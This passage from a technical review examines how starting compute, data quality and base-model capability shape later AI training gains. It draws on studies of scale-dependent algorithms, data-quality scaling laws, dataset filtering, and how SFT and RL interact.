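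Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to a developer whose compute stops growing. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, in which the Transformer's advantage at 2017 scale was somewhat higher, at 91-fold. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers. The constant-compute case has both less compute and slower growth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting compute.

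### Two sizes of model compared directly

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations into two classes. Compute-independent advances give similar benefits at low and high compute, while compute-dependent advances help mainly at larger scales and do little or even cause harm at low compute. From published results, they classed the Transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20- to 50-fold, and rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order, as compute-independent, with a gain of 1.7-fold.

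They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one innovation at a time to a baseline. In their results below, a value under 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
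| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows fit the idea of compute dependence, since both innovations did serious harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger. Neither beat the baseline at either size, however, so the experiment does not show that they would ever become worthwhile for training. (Multi-query attention has a separate benefit, because it makes a finished model much faster to run.)

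The combined gain from the advances that Sanderson and colleagues classed as independent also changed with scale, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the decline continued at larger sizes, these methods would help small developers more than large ones. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gundlach and colleagues tested more sizes, with a somewhat different set of components, and found slopes that were almost parallel.

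Such a method is also harder for a small developer to discover. A developer who tried sparse attention only at 50 million parameters would find that it nearly doubled the compute needed, and would probably abandon it. Other developers can copy a published method, but they still need enough compute to benefit from it.

### How far the evidence extends

Gundlach and colleagues get their large numbers by taking curves fitted to tiny models and extending them across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, changes the 3,360-fold total to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. In each case they tested, the scale-dependent advances still account for most of the improvement. The LSTM may also have done worse partly because researchers have spent years learning how to scale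 Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, calls the extrapolation heroic and adds that scale dependence might itself vary with scale. A slope measured below 10^18 FLOP may therefore not hold at 10^23 FLOP. The essay still describes scale dependence as an important part of the explanation for rapid progress, alongside better data.

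Mixture-of-experts may strengthen the case. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage over ordinary Transformers grows with compute. The studies differ widely on the size of that advantage. One estimates 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP.

Data on released models offer little evidence so far that newer methods have made the line steeper, which would appear as a rise in β over time in the 809-model regression. Mertens and colleagues estimated that β rose by 0.16 between the first and last periods, from a base of 0.64, with a standard error of 0.19. This is compatible with no change and also with a substantial steepening. All of their models date from after the switch to Transformers, so the regression could not have detected the effect of that switch, the largest scale-dependent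 advance.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, met the same difficulty. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and modelled each model's capability as:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained for each unit increase in log compute, and b measures the quality of methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and then tracked how b rose among frontier models. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1- to 50-fold. They hold k constant, which assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale. They warn that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this.

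Their three estimates of k were 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which do not suggest a steepening line. They could not explain the low value for Llama 3.1 and were suspicious of it. Each family had four models, so this is weak evidence, but like the lower slope among Mertens and colleagues' larger models, it hints at smaller returns on benchmarks where the experiments on loss would lead us to expect larger ones.

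### Where training compute misleads

All of these comparisons need an accurate count of compute, which is harder to get for recent frontier models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The company focused on post-training (the SFT and RL that follow pretraining) and applied it to a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The 0.56 difference is about what the frontier gains in a year.

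GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected for its size, despite the poor reception that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalled. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models and used it to predict the benefit of GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in pretraining compute over GPT-4. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction. However, OpenAI could get a larger improvement at lower cost by spending compute on a different stage of training.

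*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If that is right, these models started with the same pretraining compute but had very different capabilities. An analysis that counted only pretraining compute would attribute the whole difference to better methods, although much of it came from additional RL compute.

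Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, and Epoch AI considers the public data too sparse to establish a trend. In a 2026 essay, it also observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. That would weaken the link between compute and progress, unless undisclosed RL compute grew over that year.

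Training compute also leaves out the compute that reasoning models use while answering, which makes them look unusually efficient. By one estimate that Epoch AI lists, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about 10 times the training compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for this reason. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Their finding that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance therefore describes the period before reasoning models became the leading models.

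A small model's performance can also depend on compute used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This is an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold if only the student's compute is counted, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute and produced no more capability than the teacher already had. A developer that already has a large model can produce efficient small ones with little additional compute, so part of what looks like skill with small models may be a benefit of high starting compute.

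Comparisons between individual models can be very misleading as a result. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and that GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, every year. The two companies may instead have differed in efficiency, or in how much they spent outside the training runs that outsiders count.

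Even a perfect record of training runs would not capture all of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on media accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Two developers could therefore release models with equal training compute while one had several times the capacity to prepare the next model. A test of whether a developer's starting compute predicts its later gains would need to measure that capacity at the start of the period, and none of these studies does.

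## Starting data quality

Developers pretrain on web text that ranges from textbooks to advertising, so two developers using the same amount of compute can give their models very different amounts to learn. The effect of data quality is harder to measure than the effect of compute because data quality has no unit.

### What counts as quality

In its narrowest sense, data quality means freedom from errors. People who manage structured records, such as customer databases, grade them on accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025, *Scaling Laws Revisited*). Web text is harder to grade because nobody has a correct version to check it against.

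Some researchers look for relevance instead. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by how closely they match the benchmarks the model will later be tested on. Others value a diversity of subjects and kinds of reasoning, and some value difficulty. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues selected difficult examples by keeping only answers longer than 4,096 tokens, since longer answers often contain more complex reasoning. According to *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026), RL works best on problems that are challenging but not too hard for the particular model.

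Developers often train a small classifier to recognise text that resembles a set of good examples. The classifier for DCLM, an open pretraining dataset, was trained with forum explanations and instruction-following examples as the good set and ordinary web pages as the bad one. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined such a classifier and found that it gave many well-formed, informative texts, often resembling news articles, a 0% chance of being high quality. It gave some meaningless strings that looked like symbols a 100% chance.

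Researchers can judge a dataset by the model it produces instead of by its text. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls one dataset better than another if it leads to a lower loss after developers have tuned the training settings separately for each. This definition is precise, but which dataset is better can change with the size of the model, the text used to measure the loss and the compute available. There is no single measure of quality because a document's value depends on what the developer wants from it and what else the model has learned.

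### A scaling law that includes quality

Subramanyam and colleagues reduced quality to a single number, Q, and added it to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in the Chinchilla work:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the share of the data that is uncorrupted, so a dataset that is 10% corrupted has a Q of 0.9. The exponent β sets how quickly extra data lowers the loss, and γ sets how much corruption raises it. With clean data, Q equals 1 and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

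They estimated the exponents by deliberately corrupting data. For translation, they trained models of about 133 million parameters on 500,000, 1 million or 2 million pairs of English and German sentences. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the pairs by blanking out half the tokens in each. For language modelling, they trained a small Llama-style model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text, and corrupted documents by replacing half their tokens with random ones. Each task had 63 runs, with three repetitions for each combination of three dataset sizes and seven levels of corruption.

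The more outlier-resistant fitting method gave β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173 for translation, and β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401 for language modelling.

These exponents determine how much clean data a noisy dataset is worth. Setting the loss from D noisy tokens equal to the loss from a smaller clean set gives:

equivalent clean data = D × Q^(γ/β)

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of text, with a quarter of the documents corrupted. For language modelling, γ/β is 1.01 and 0.75^1.01 is about 0.75, so the set is worth about 7.5 billion clean tokens. The developer would have done about as well by deleting the corrupted documents, even though they still contained half their original words. Corruption did less harm in translation, where γ/β is 0.69, so 2 million sentence pairs with a quarter of them corrupted are worth about 1.64 million clean pairs.

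As quality declines, the effective amount of data falls less than proportionally in translation, but almost exactly proportionally in language modelling. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the fall is less than proportional in both tasks because γ is below 1 in both. But γ describes how quality affects the loss, while the effective amount of data depends on γ/β.

The formula has had only limited testing. Each task used one size of model, so the experiments don't show how quality interacts with N. As an out-of-sample check, Subramanyam and colleagues measured the language models' loss on more unseen text and refitted the formula. It fit this text too, and the estimate of β barely changed, but γ fell from 0.401 to 0.337, which would make the same 10 billion noisy tokens worth 7.8 billion clean ones. A stricter test would fit the formula to the smaller datasets and predict the loss on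 a larger one.

### Shifting the curve or changing its slope

In this formula, Q multiplies the data-dependent part of the loss by a constant and does not change β. At every dataset size, corrupting a quarter of the documents makes that part 12% higher, and the developer needs about 1.34 times as many tokens to compensate. As with compute, the loss penalty shrinks only in absolute terms, from 0.12 at 100 million tokens to 0.02 at 10 billion. Bansal and colleagues earlier found the same pattern in translation, where moderate noise shifted the scaling curve without changing its exponent.

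If quality changed the exponent instead, better data would speed up later progress. Suppose β were 0.40 for clean data and 0.36 for noisy data, and both gave the same loss at some starting size. If one developer then increased its clean data a thousandfold, another using noisy data would need 2.2 times as much data to reach the same loss. After a millionfold increase, it would need 4.6 times as much.

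*ScalingFilter* (2024) offers some evidence of a steeper slope. Larger GPT-2 models outperformed smaller ones by a wider margin at predicting Wikipedia, books and selected web pages than at predicting unfiltered web text. However, this comparison varied the test text, not the training text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison that varied the training data, for models that learn to match images with captions. Models trained on OpenAI's filtered dataset had a steeper exponent than those trained on LAION, a public dataset, though the two datasets may have differed in more than quality.

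Injecting noise is an incomplete test of data quality because it leaves out most of what makes real data good or bad. Subramanyam and colleagues gave their uncorrupted web text a Q of 1, although it had the usual flaws of web text. A dataset made of one flawless document copied a million times would also have a Q of 1. Subramanyam and colleagues proposed a broader formula that adds up noise, narrow coverage, repetition and synthetic text, but they varied only noise. Real low-quality text also differs from text with injected noise. *InfoLaw* (2026) sorted web pages with two widely used quality scores and found that the lowest scorers were mostly advertisements and pages with little information.

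Fluent but false text may do more harm than either. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that a large model can learn to tell random text from real text, but that enough documents naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach it the wrong answer. They searched web pages for material related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The other three subjects they checked had even fewer contradicting pages relative to supporting ones.

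### Whether later training can make up for a poor start

Akter and colleagues tested whether a model that lacks good data early on can catch up. They pretrained four models of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained without dedicated reasoning data. For the other three, a fifth of the mixture was questions with worked answers, mainly in mathematics, code and science. One of these three used a small, carefully selected set, another used a large, diverse set of uneven quality, and the third used both. All four models then went through the same SFT on the small, high-quality set. The table gives average scores in per cent.

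| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | 52.70 | 34.01 |
| Small, high-quality set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, diverse set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The scores after SFT are lower because the tests are harder, so subtracting one column from the other does not give a gain. The table does show that models that started with better data scored higher later. Even with twice the SFT data, the model without early reasoning data scored 3.3 points below the weakest of the other three. Akter and colleagues report that the doubling improved its score by 7.4 points, but they measure from a baseline of 26.62, which seems to be an average over several SFT datasets. The improvement is 4.1 points when measured from 29.92, the model's score with the same high-quality dataset before doubling.

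The published scores for the last stage, RL, do not support the paper's further claim that the early advantage widens at every stage, which would mean that a better start predicts larger gains. After SFT, Akter and colleagues applied RL to the model with no early reasoning data and to the model with both sets, then retested both on the same benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. The stronger model's lead in mathematics shrank from 21.9 points to 18.8, because RL raised the weaker model by 3.3 points and the stronger one by only 0.2. The lead shrank from 25.1 points to 19.3 in code and grew from 17.9 to 18.5 in science. The leads in mathematics and code also narrowed in log-odds. Each recipe produced only one pretrained model, so chance may explain changes of this size, but they look more like slow catch-up than a widening lead.

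The experiment also did not match the amounts of reasoning data used in the two stages. The earlier stage used 200 billion tokens, a fifth of its 1 trillion total, while SFT used 4.8 million examples. The results therefore show that a realistic amount of extra SFT did not close the gap, but they do not show that a given token of reasoning data is worth more when used earlier in training.

Two models scored almost the same after pretraining, 64.09 and 64.07, but the one that had also seen the high-quality set was 4.25 points ahead after SFT. Akter and colleagues interpret this as a latent benefit that appears only after SFT. Familiarity could also explain the lead, because the SFT examples came from the same high-quality set. The model trained on the diverse set alone didn't have that advantage but still led the model with no early reasoning data by 17 points.

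Poor data later in training can also outweigh the advantage of good early data. The three models with early reasoning data averaged 30.9% in mathematics after SFT on the combined, mixed-quality set, while the model without early reasoning data scored 42.8% after SFT on the high-quality set. But the models trained on the mixed set did better at instruction-following, with 56.4% against 30.6%.

Other work suggests that early data has lasting effects. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a study of languages with little available text, in which exposure to other languages helped more during pretraining than later. It also cites evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove with later training, which matters when choosing data for safety. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which applied RL to checkpoints saved during pretraining, reports that targeted pretraining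 data matters more for RL than model size.

### Ranking datasets with small pilot runs

Developers can rarely afford to pretrain a full-size model on every candidate dataset, so they usually train small pilot models and choose the dataset that produces the best one. This works only if the datasets' ranking by model performance stays the same as models grow. If one dataset leads by a constant factor at every size, developers will find it with pilot models. But if performance improves faster with model size on another dataset, they may choose the wrong one.

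In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can be used to predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination of dataset and size. The dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

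Some of those reversals are real and others are noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores between runs that differed only in their random start could reach 2 percentage points on most tasks. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves for two datasets cross, but could not easily tell a true crossing from chance. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several pilot sizes with scaling laws. None ranked the datasets more accurately than a single pilot size did with the same compute, even though only extrapolation could in principle predict a crossing.

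How well small pilot models ranked datasets depended heavily on the benchmark. They could rank datasets for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with five orders of magnitude less compute than some other tests needed. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they were hardly better than guessing. Because of the floor effect, a benchmark that every pilot fails cannot separate good data from bad. Scoring the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, helped on some of these benchmarks. It raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from about chance to 80% on two coding benchmarks, but did not help with mathematics.

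Pilots can also go wrong because of their training settings. Wang and colleagues trained a model of 125 million parameters on DCLM and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. DCLM was better at one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model during training), and the other version was better at a slightly higher one. To explain the reversal, they approximated the change in loss after one training step:

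change in loss ≈ −η × a + η² × c/2

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data pushes the model towards lower loss on the validation text, and c measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0079. At 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.06 and the second by 0.07, so the order reverses.

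Very small learning rates make the overshoot term negligible. Wang and colleagues cut the pilot's learning rate to a thirtieth of a common value. Its ranking of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. Pilots can therefore be very reliable over roughly an eightfold increase in model size, but neither study tested models above 1 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger.

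### Why the best filter depends on compute

Strict filtering leaves less text. DCLM's final version keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer with enough compute to train on more text must either reuse the same documents or accept worse ones.

Goyal and colleagues trained models to match images to captions, using either a full set of 128 million image-caption pairs or the best 10% according to LAION's filter. After training on 128 million samples, including repeats, average accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filtered set. This advantage then shrank, and beyond about 450 million samples, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the full set was better.

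Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal by giving each sample a utility, the exponent in its scaling law, which decays with repetition:

utility on viewing k + 1 = first utility × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repetitions that halves the utility. If good pairs start with twice the utility of ordinary ones and τ is 4, a good pair on its fifth viewing is only as useful as an ordinary pair the model has never seen. High quality then brings faster progress at first and slower progress later, so a regression of gain on starting quality could give a positive or negative coefficient, depending on when the measurement period ends.

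Language models repeat their data less, but their best filter may also change with compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared four filters without repeating any text. Keeping the top 3% of documents worked best below 10^21 FLOP, the top 10% at around 10^22, and the top 30% beyond 10^23. Larger models may be better at learning from noisy text. *InfoLaw* likewise predicts that the best choice of data shifts from quality towards diversity as the budget grows. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a different kind of filter and found no clear trend after accounting for noise. It suggests that the other result depends on extrapolation.

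Filtering can still help when the filtered data has to be repeated. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass over a dataset ten times larger, across budgets that differed by orders of magnitude. This result required adjusting the training settings. Because the larger dataset was not repeated, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer has enough compute to repeat both.

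Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it, and trained models of increasing size until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With the most compute, it gave the best results, but only for models with at least 330 million parameters.

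Large models could even benefit from deliberately damaged text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with shuffled words to the training data. A model with 15 million parameters got worse, but with enough training, a model with 330 million did better with these documents than without them. A shuffled document about France still has "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can use that.

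The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the dataset. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens. They estimated that unfiltered text would outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at about 10^30 FLOP, which is some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The 10^30 figure relies on a 24,000-fold extrapolation in dataset size. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce.

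The same interaction can make the results of a pilot run misleading. A small model can train on part of a strictly filtered dataset without repeating any documents, but a frontier model might have to repeat the whole dataset many times. Mohri and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the web sample before filtering it, so that good text was as scarce in their small runs as it would be in a large one.

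## Starting capability and the gains from later training

Developers use compute and data to train a base model, which they then train further with SFT and RL. A better base model might only keep its lead through this later training, or it might gain more than a weaker model and widen the lead. The best evidence comes from experiments that give base models of different quality the same later training, as the checkpoint forks described earlier do.

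### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran such an experiment on chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games written out as moves. SFT then taught the models to list several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, a model received a reward of 1 for a puzzle if all its moves matched the solution, and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues applied RL at four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from base models with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

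They summarised the results on 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, C is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term, f(L), is the score after the reference amount of RL. The slope, g(N, T), is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

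Models with a better start did better on both terms of the formula. Those with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). The slope rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). The formula also predicted each run well when Shen and colleagues fitted it to all the others.

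Under this law, a lead grows during RL. Suppose that after 10^18 FLOP of RL one model scores 30% and another 26%, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the first and 7 to the second. After 10^20 FLOP they score 50% and 40%, so the lead has grown from 4 points to 10. In this example, a better start predicts a higher later score and a larger gain, both in total and for each tenfold increase in RL compute.

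The evidence for a higher level is stronger than the evidence for a faster gain, because the slope depends on where a model is on its learning curve. Over a long RL run, scores tend to follow an S-shape, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near a ceiling. Shen and colleagues derived the slope at any point on such a curve:

slope = γ × ln 10 × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, and γ sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 10%, A is 90% and γ is 0.5, the slope is 23 points per tenfold increase in compute when the model scores 50%, but only about 5 points when it scores 15% or 85%. A model in the middle of its curve therefore seems to learn faster than one near the bottom, even if the two curves have the same shape. But on the easiest puzzles, the slopes of the 200-million and 680-million-parameter models flattened as they approached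 their ceiling. Because the law uses success rates instead of log-odds, a steeper slope does not by itself show that a better base model learns faster.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on the 20-million-parameter models far enough along the curve to estimate its ceiling. Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings, which suggests that their advantage would last.

Pretraining data also seemed to affect the slope more than model size did. In the joint fit, the coefficient on log tokens was about twice the coefficient on log parameters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found a similar contrast in mathematics. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than one with 1 billion both before and after RL, but RL did not raise its score by more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's original 50 billion pretraining tokens made its gain from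 RL much larger.

To test whether the chess law applies to text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same SFT and RL. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope again rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess, but the replication covers only one model size and one pretraining run. The chess numbers probably do not apply to language models, since a chess model has a vocabulary of 81 tokens, needs no knowledge of the world and gives answers that can be checked exactly.

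These comparisons let the better base model use more total compute. Shen and colleagues held the total fixed and found that small budgets were best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because extra RL did not make up for a weak base model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Improving the base model therefore helps a great deal when it is weak, and less as it gets stronger.

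### When more pretraining lowers the final score

Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

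The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but the fine-tuned models did not. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of checkpoints pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Because the stronger base model had the lower final score, a regression of gain on starting score would have a slope below −1.

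Springer and colleagues trace the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity. They pretrained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, did more damage to the models with longer pretraining when the learning rate was fixed.

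Extra pretraining improves the final model only if it lowers the base model's loss by more than it raises the damage from fine-tuning. For example, if it lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises the damage from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss after fine-tuning rises from 3.10 to 3.15. The point at which extra pretraining starts to hurt comes earlier when fine-tuning changes the weights more. A developer can delay it by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn less.

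Several differences could reconcile this result with the chess law, including the length of pretraining relative to model size. OLMo-1B had trained on roughly 2,300 tokens per parameter before its fine-tuned scores began to fall, while the mathematics replication by Shen and colleagues stopped at 200. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline after 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Pretraining length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the smallest chess models may have trained for nearly as long relative to their size as OLMo-1B without getting worse.

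The two studies also measured different things. Shen and colleagues tested chess models on chess, which every stage of their training had taught. Much of the damage to OLMo-1B was to abilities that the fine-tuning did not teach. When Springer and colleagues trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with more pretraining, although some language skills got worse. However, the drop in AlpacaEval scores shows that the trained skill can get worse too.

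RL may do less damage than SFT. In *RL Excursions*, SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. But Springer and colleagues did not test RL, and *RL Excursions* pretrained its main model on at most 50 billion tokens, so neither study shows whether RL would also do little damage to a heavily overtrained model. The evidence so far supports a benefit from better pretraining over a wide range, though the effect may reverse for small models that are pretrained for very long and then substantially fine-tuned.

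### Why the score after SFT can mislead

A model's starting capability can be measured by its pretraining loss or by its benchmark score after SFT. Developers often choose the model with the best score after SFT for RL. In the chess experiment, pretraining loss predicted scores after a large amount of RL better than it predicted scores after SFT alone. SFT may therefore create differences between models that RL later removes.

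Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, compared scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with scores after subsequent reinforcement learning (RL) in hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They varied the SFT data and the number of passes over it, then applied RL and tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks. Eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score after SFT than two passes did, but a visibly lower score after RL. Training on the shortest examples raised scores quickly during SFT but led to smaller gains from RL than training on a random selection. SFT substantially improved Qwen3-4B's score, but the model performed worse after SFT and RL than after RL alone.

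With the same SFT budget, training twice on half the examples usually worked better than training once on all of them, both before and after RL. SFT scores also partly predicted scores after RL, explaining 43% of the variation among models derived from Llama 3 8B.

Kang and colleagues proposed two better predictors. The first is the model's loss on SFT examples that it has not trained on. With too many passes, this loss rises even while the benchmark score improves, which suggests that the model has begun to memorise its examples. The second is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. They used k = 64 and compared how well each measure ranked the models by their results after RL:

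| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | SFT score | Loss on unseen examples | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples they used | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples they used | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The entries are rank correlations. The last two rows have no entry for loss because runs on different datasets lack a common set of unseen examples.

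Pass@k distinguishes models that score the same on a single attempt. Suppose one model always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the others, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem. Both score 10% with one attempt, but with 64 attempts the first still scores 10% and the second scores 99.9%. The RL method in these studies has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The second model produces successes to reinforce on nearly every problem, but the first never produces an above-average attempt, because its attempts at any one problem either all succeed or all fail.

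These correlations are with performance after RL, not with the size of the gain. Each also compares variants of a single model, so they do not show that pass@64 can rank models with different pretraining. Kang and colleagues reported the best result from at least four RL runs for each SFT recipe, which favours recipes with variable results.

A more drastic experiment found no relationship. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of an SFT dataset of school mathematics problems. One version kept the original solutions. In the others, they inserted errors of six common types into between 10% and 100% of the solutions, for example by changing a division to a multiplication and carrying the wrong result through to the answer. They then gave all 361 models the same RL on uncorrupted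 problems.

The model scored 43.6% after SFT on correct solutions and 60.7% after subsequent RL, with two attempts per problem. After SFT on the worst of the corrupted versions, it gave almost no correct answers. After RL, however, every corrupted version finished no more than 1.83 points below the model trained on correct solutions. The correlation between scores before and after RL was between −0.06 and 0.00 for every number of attempts from 1 to 32, and was never statistically significant.

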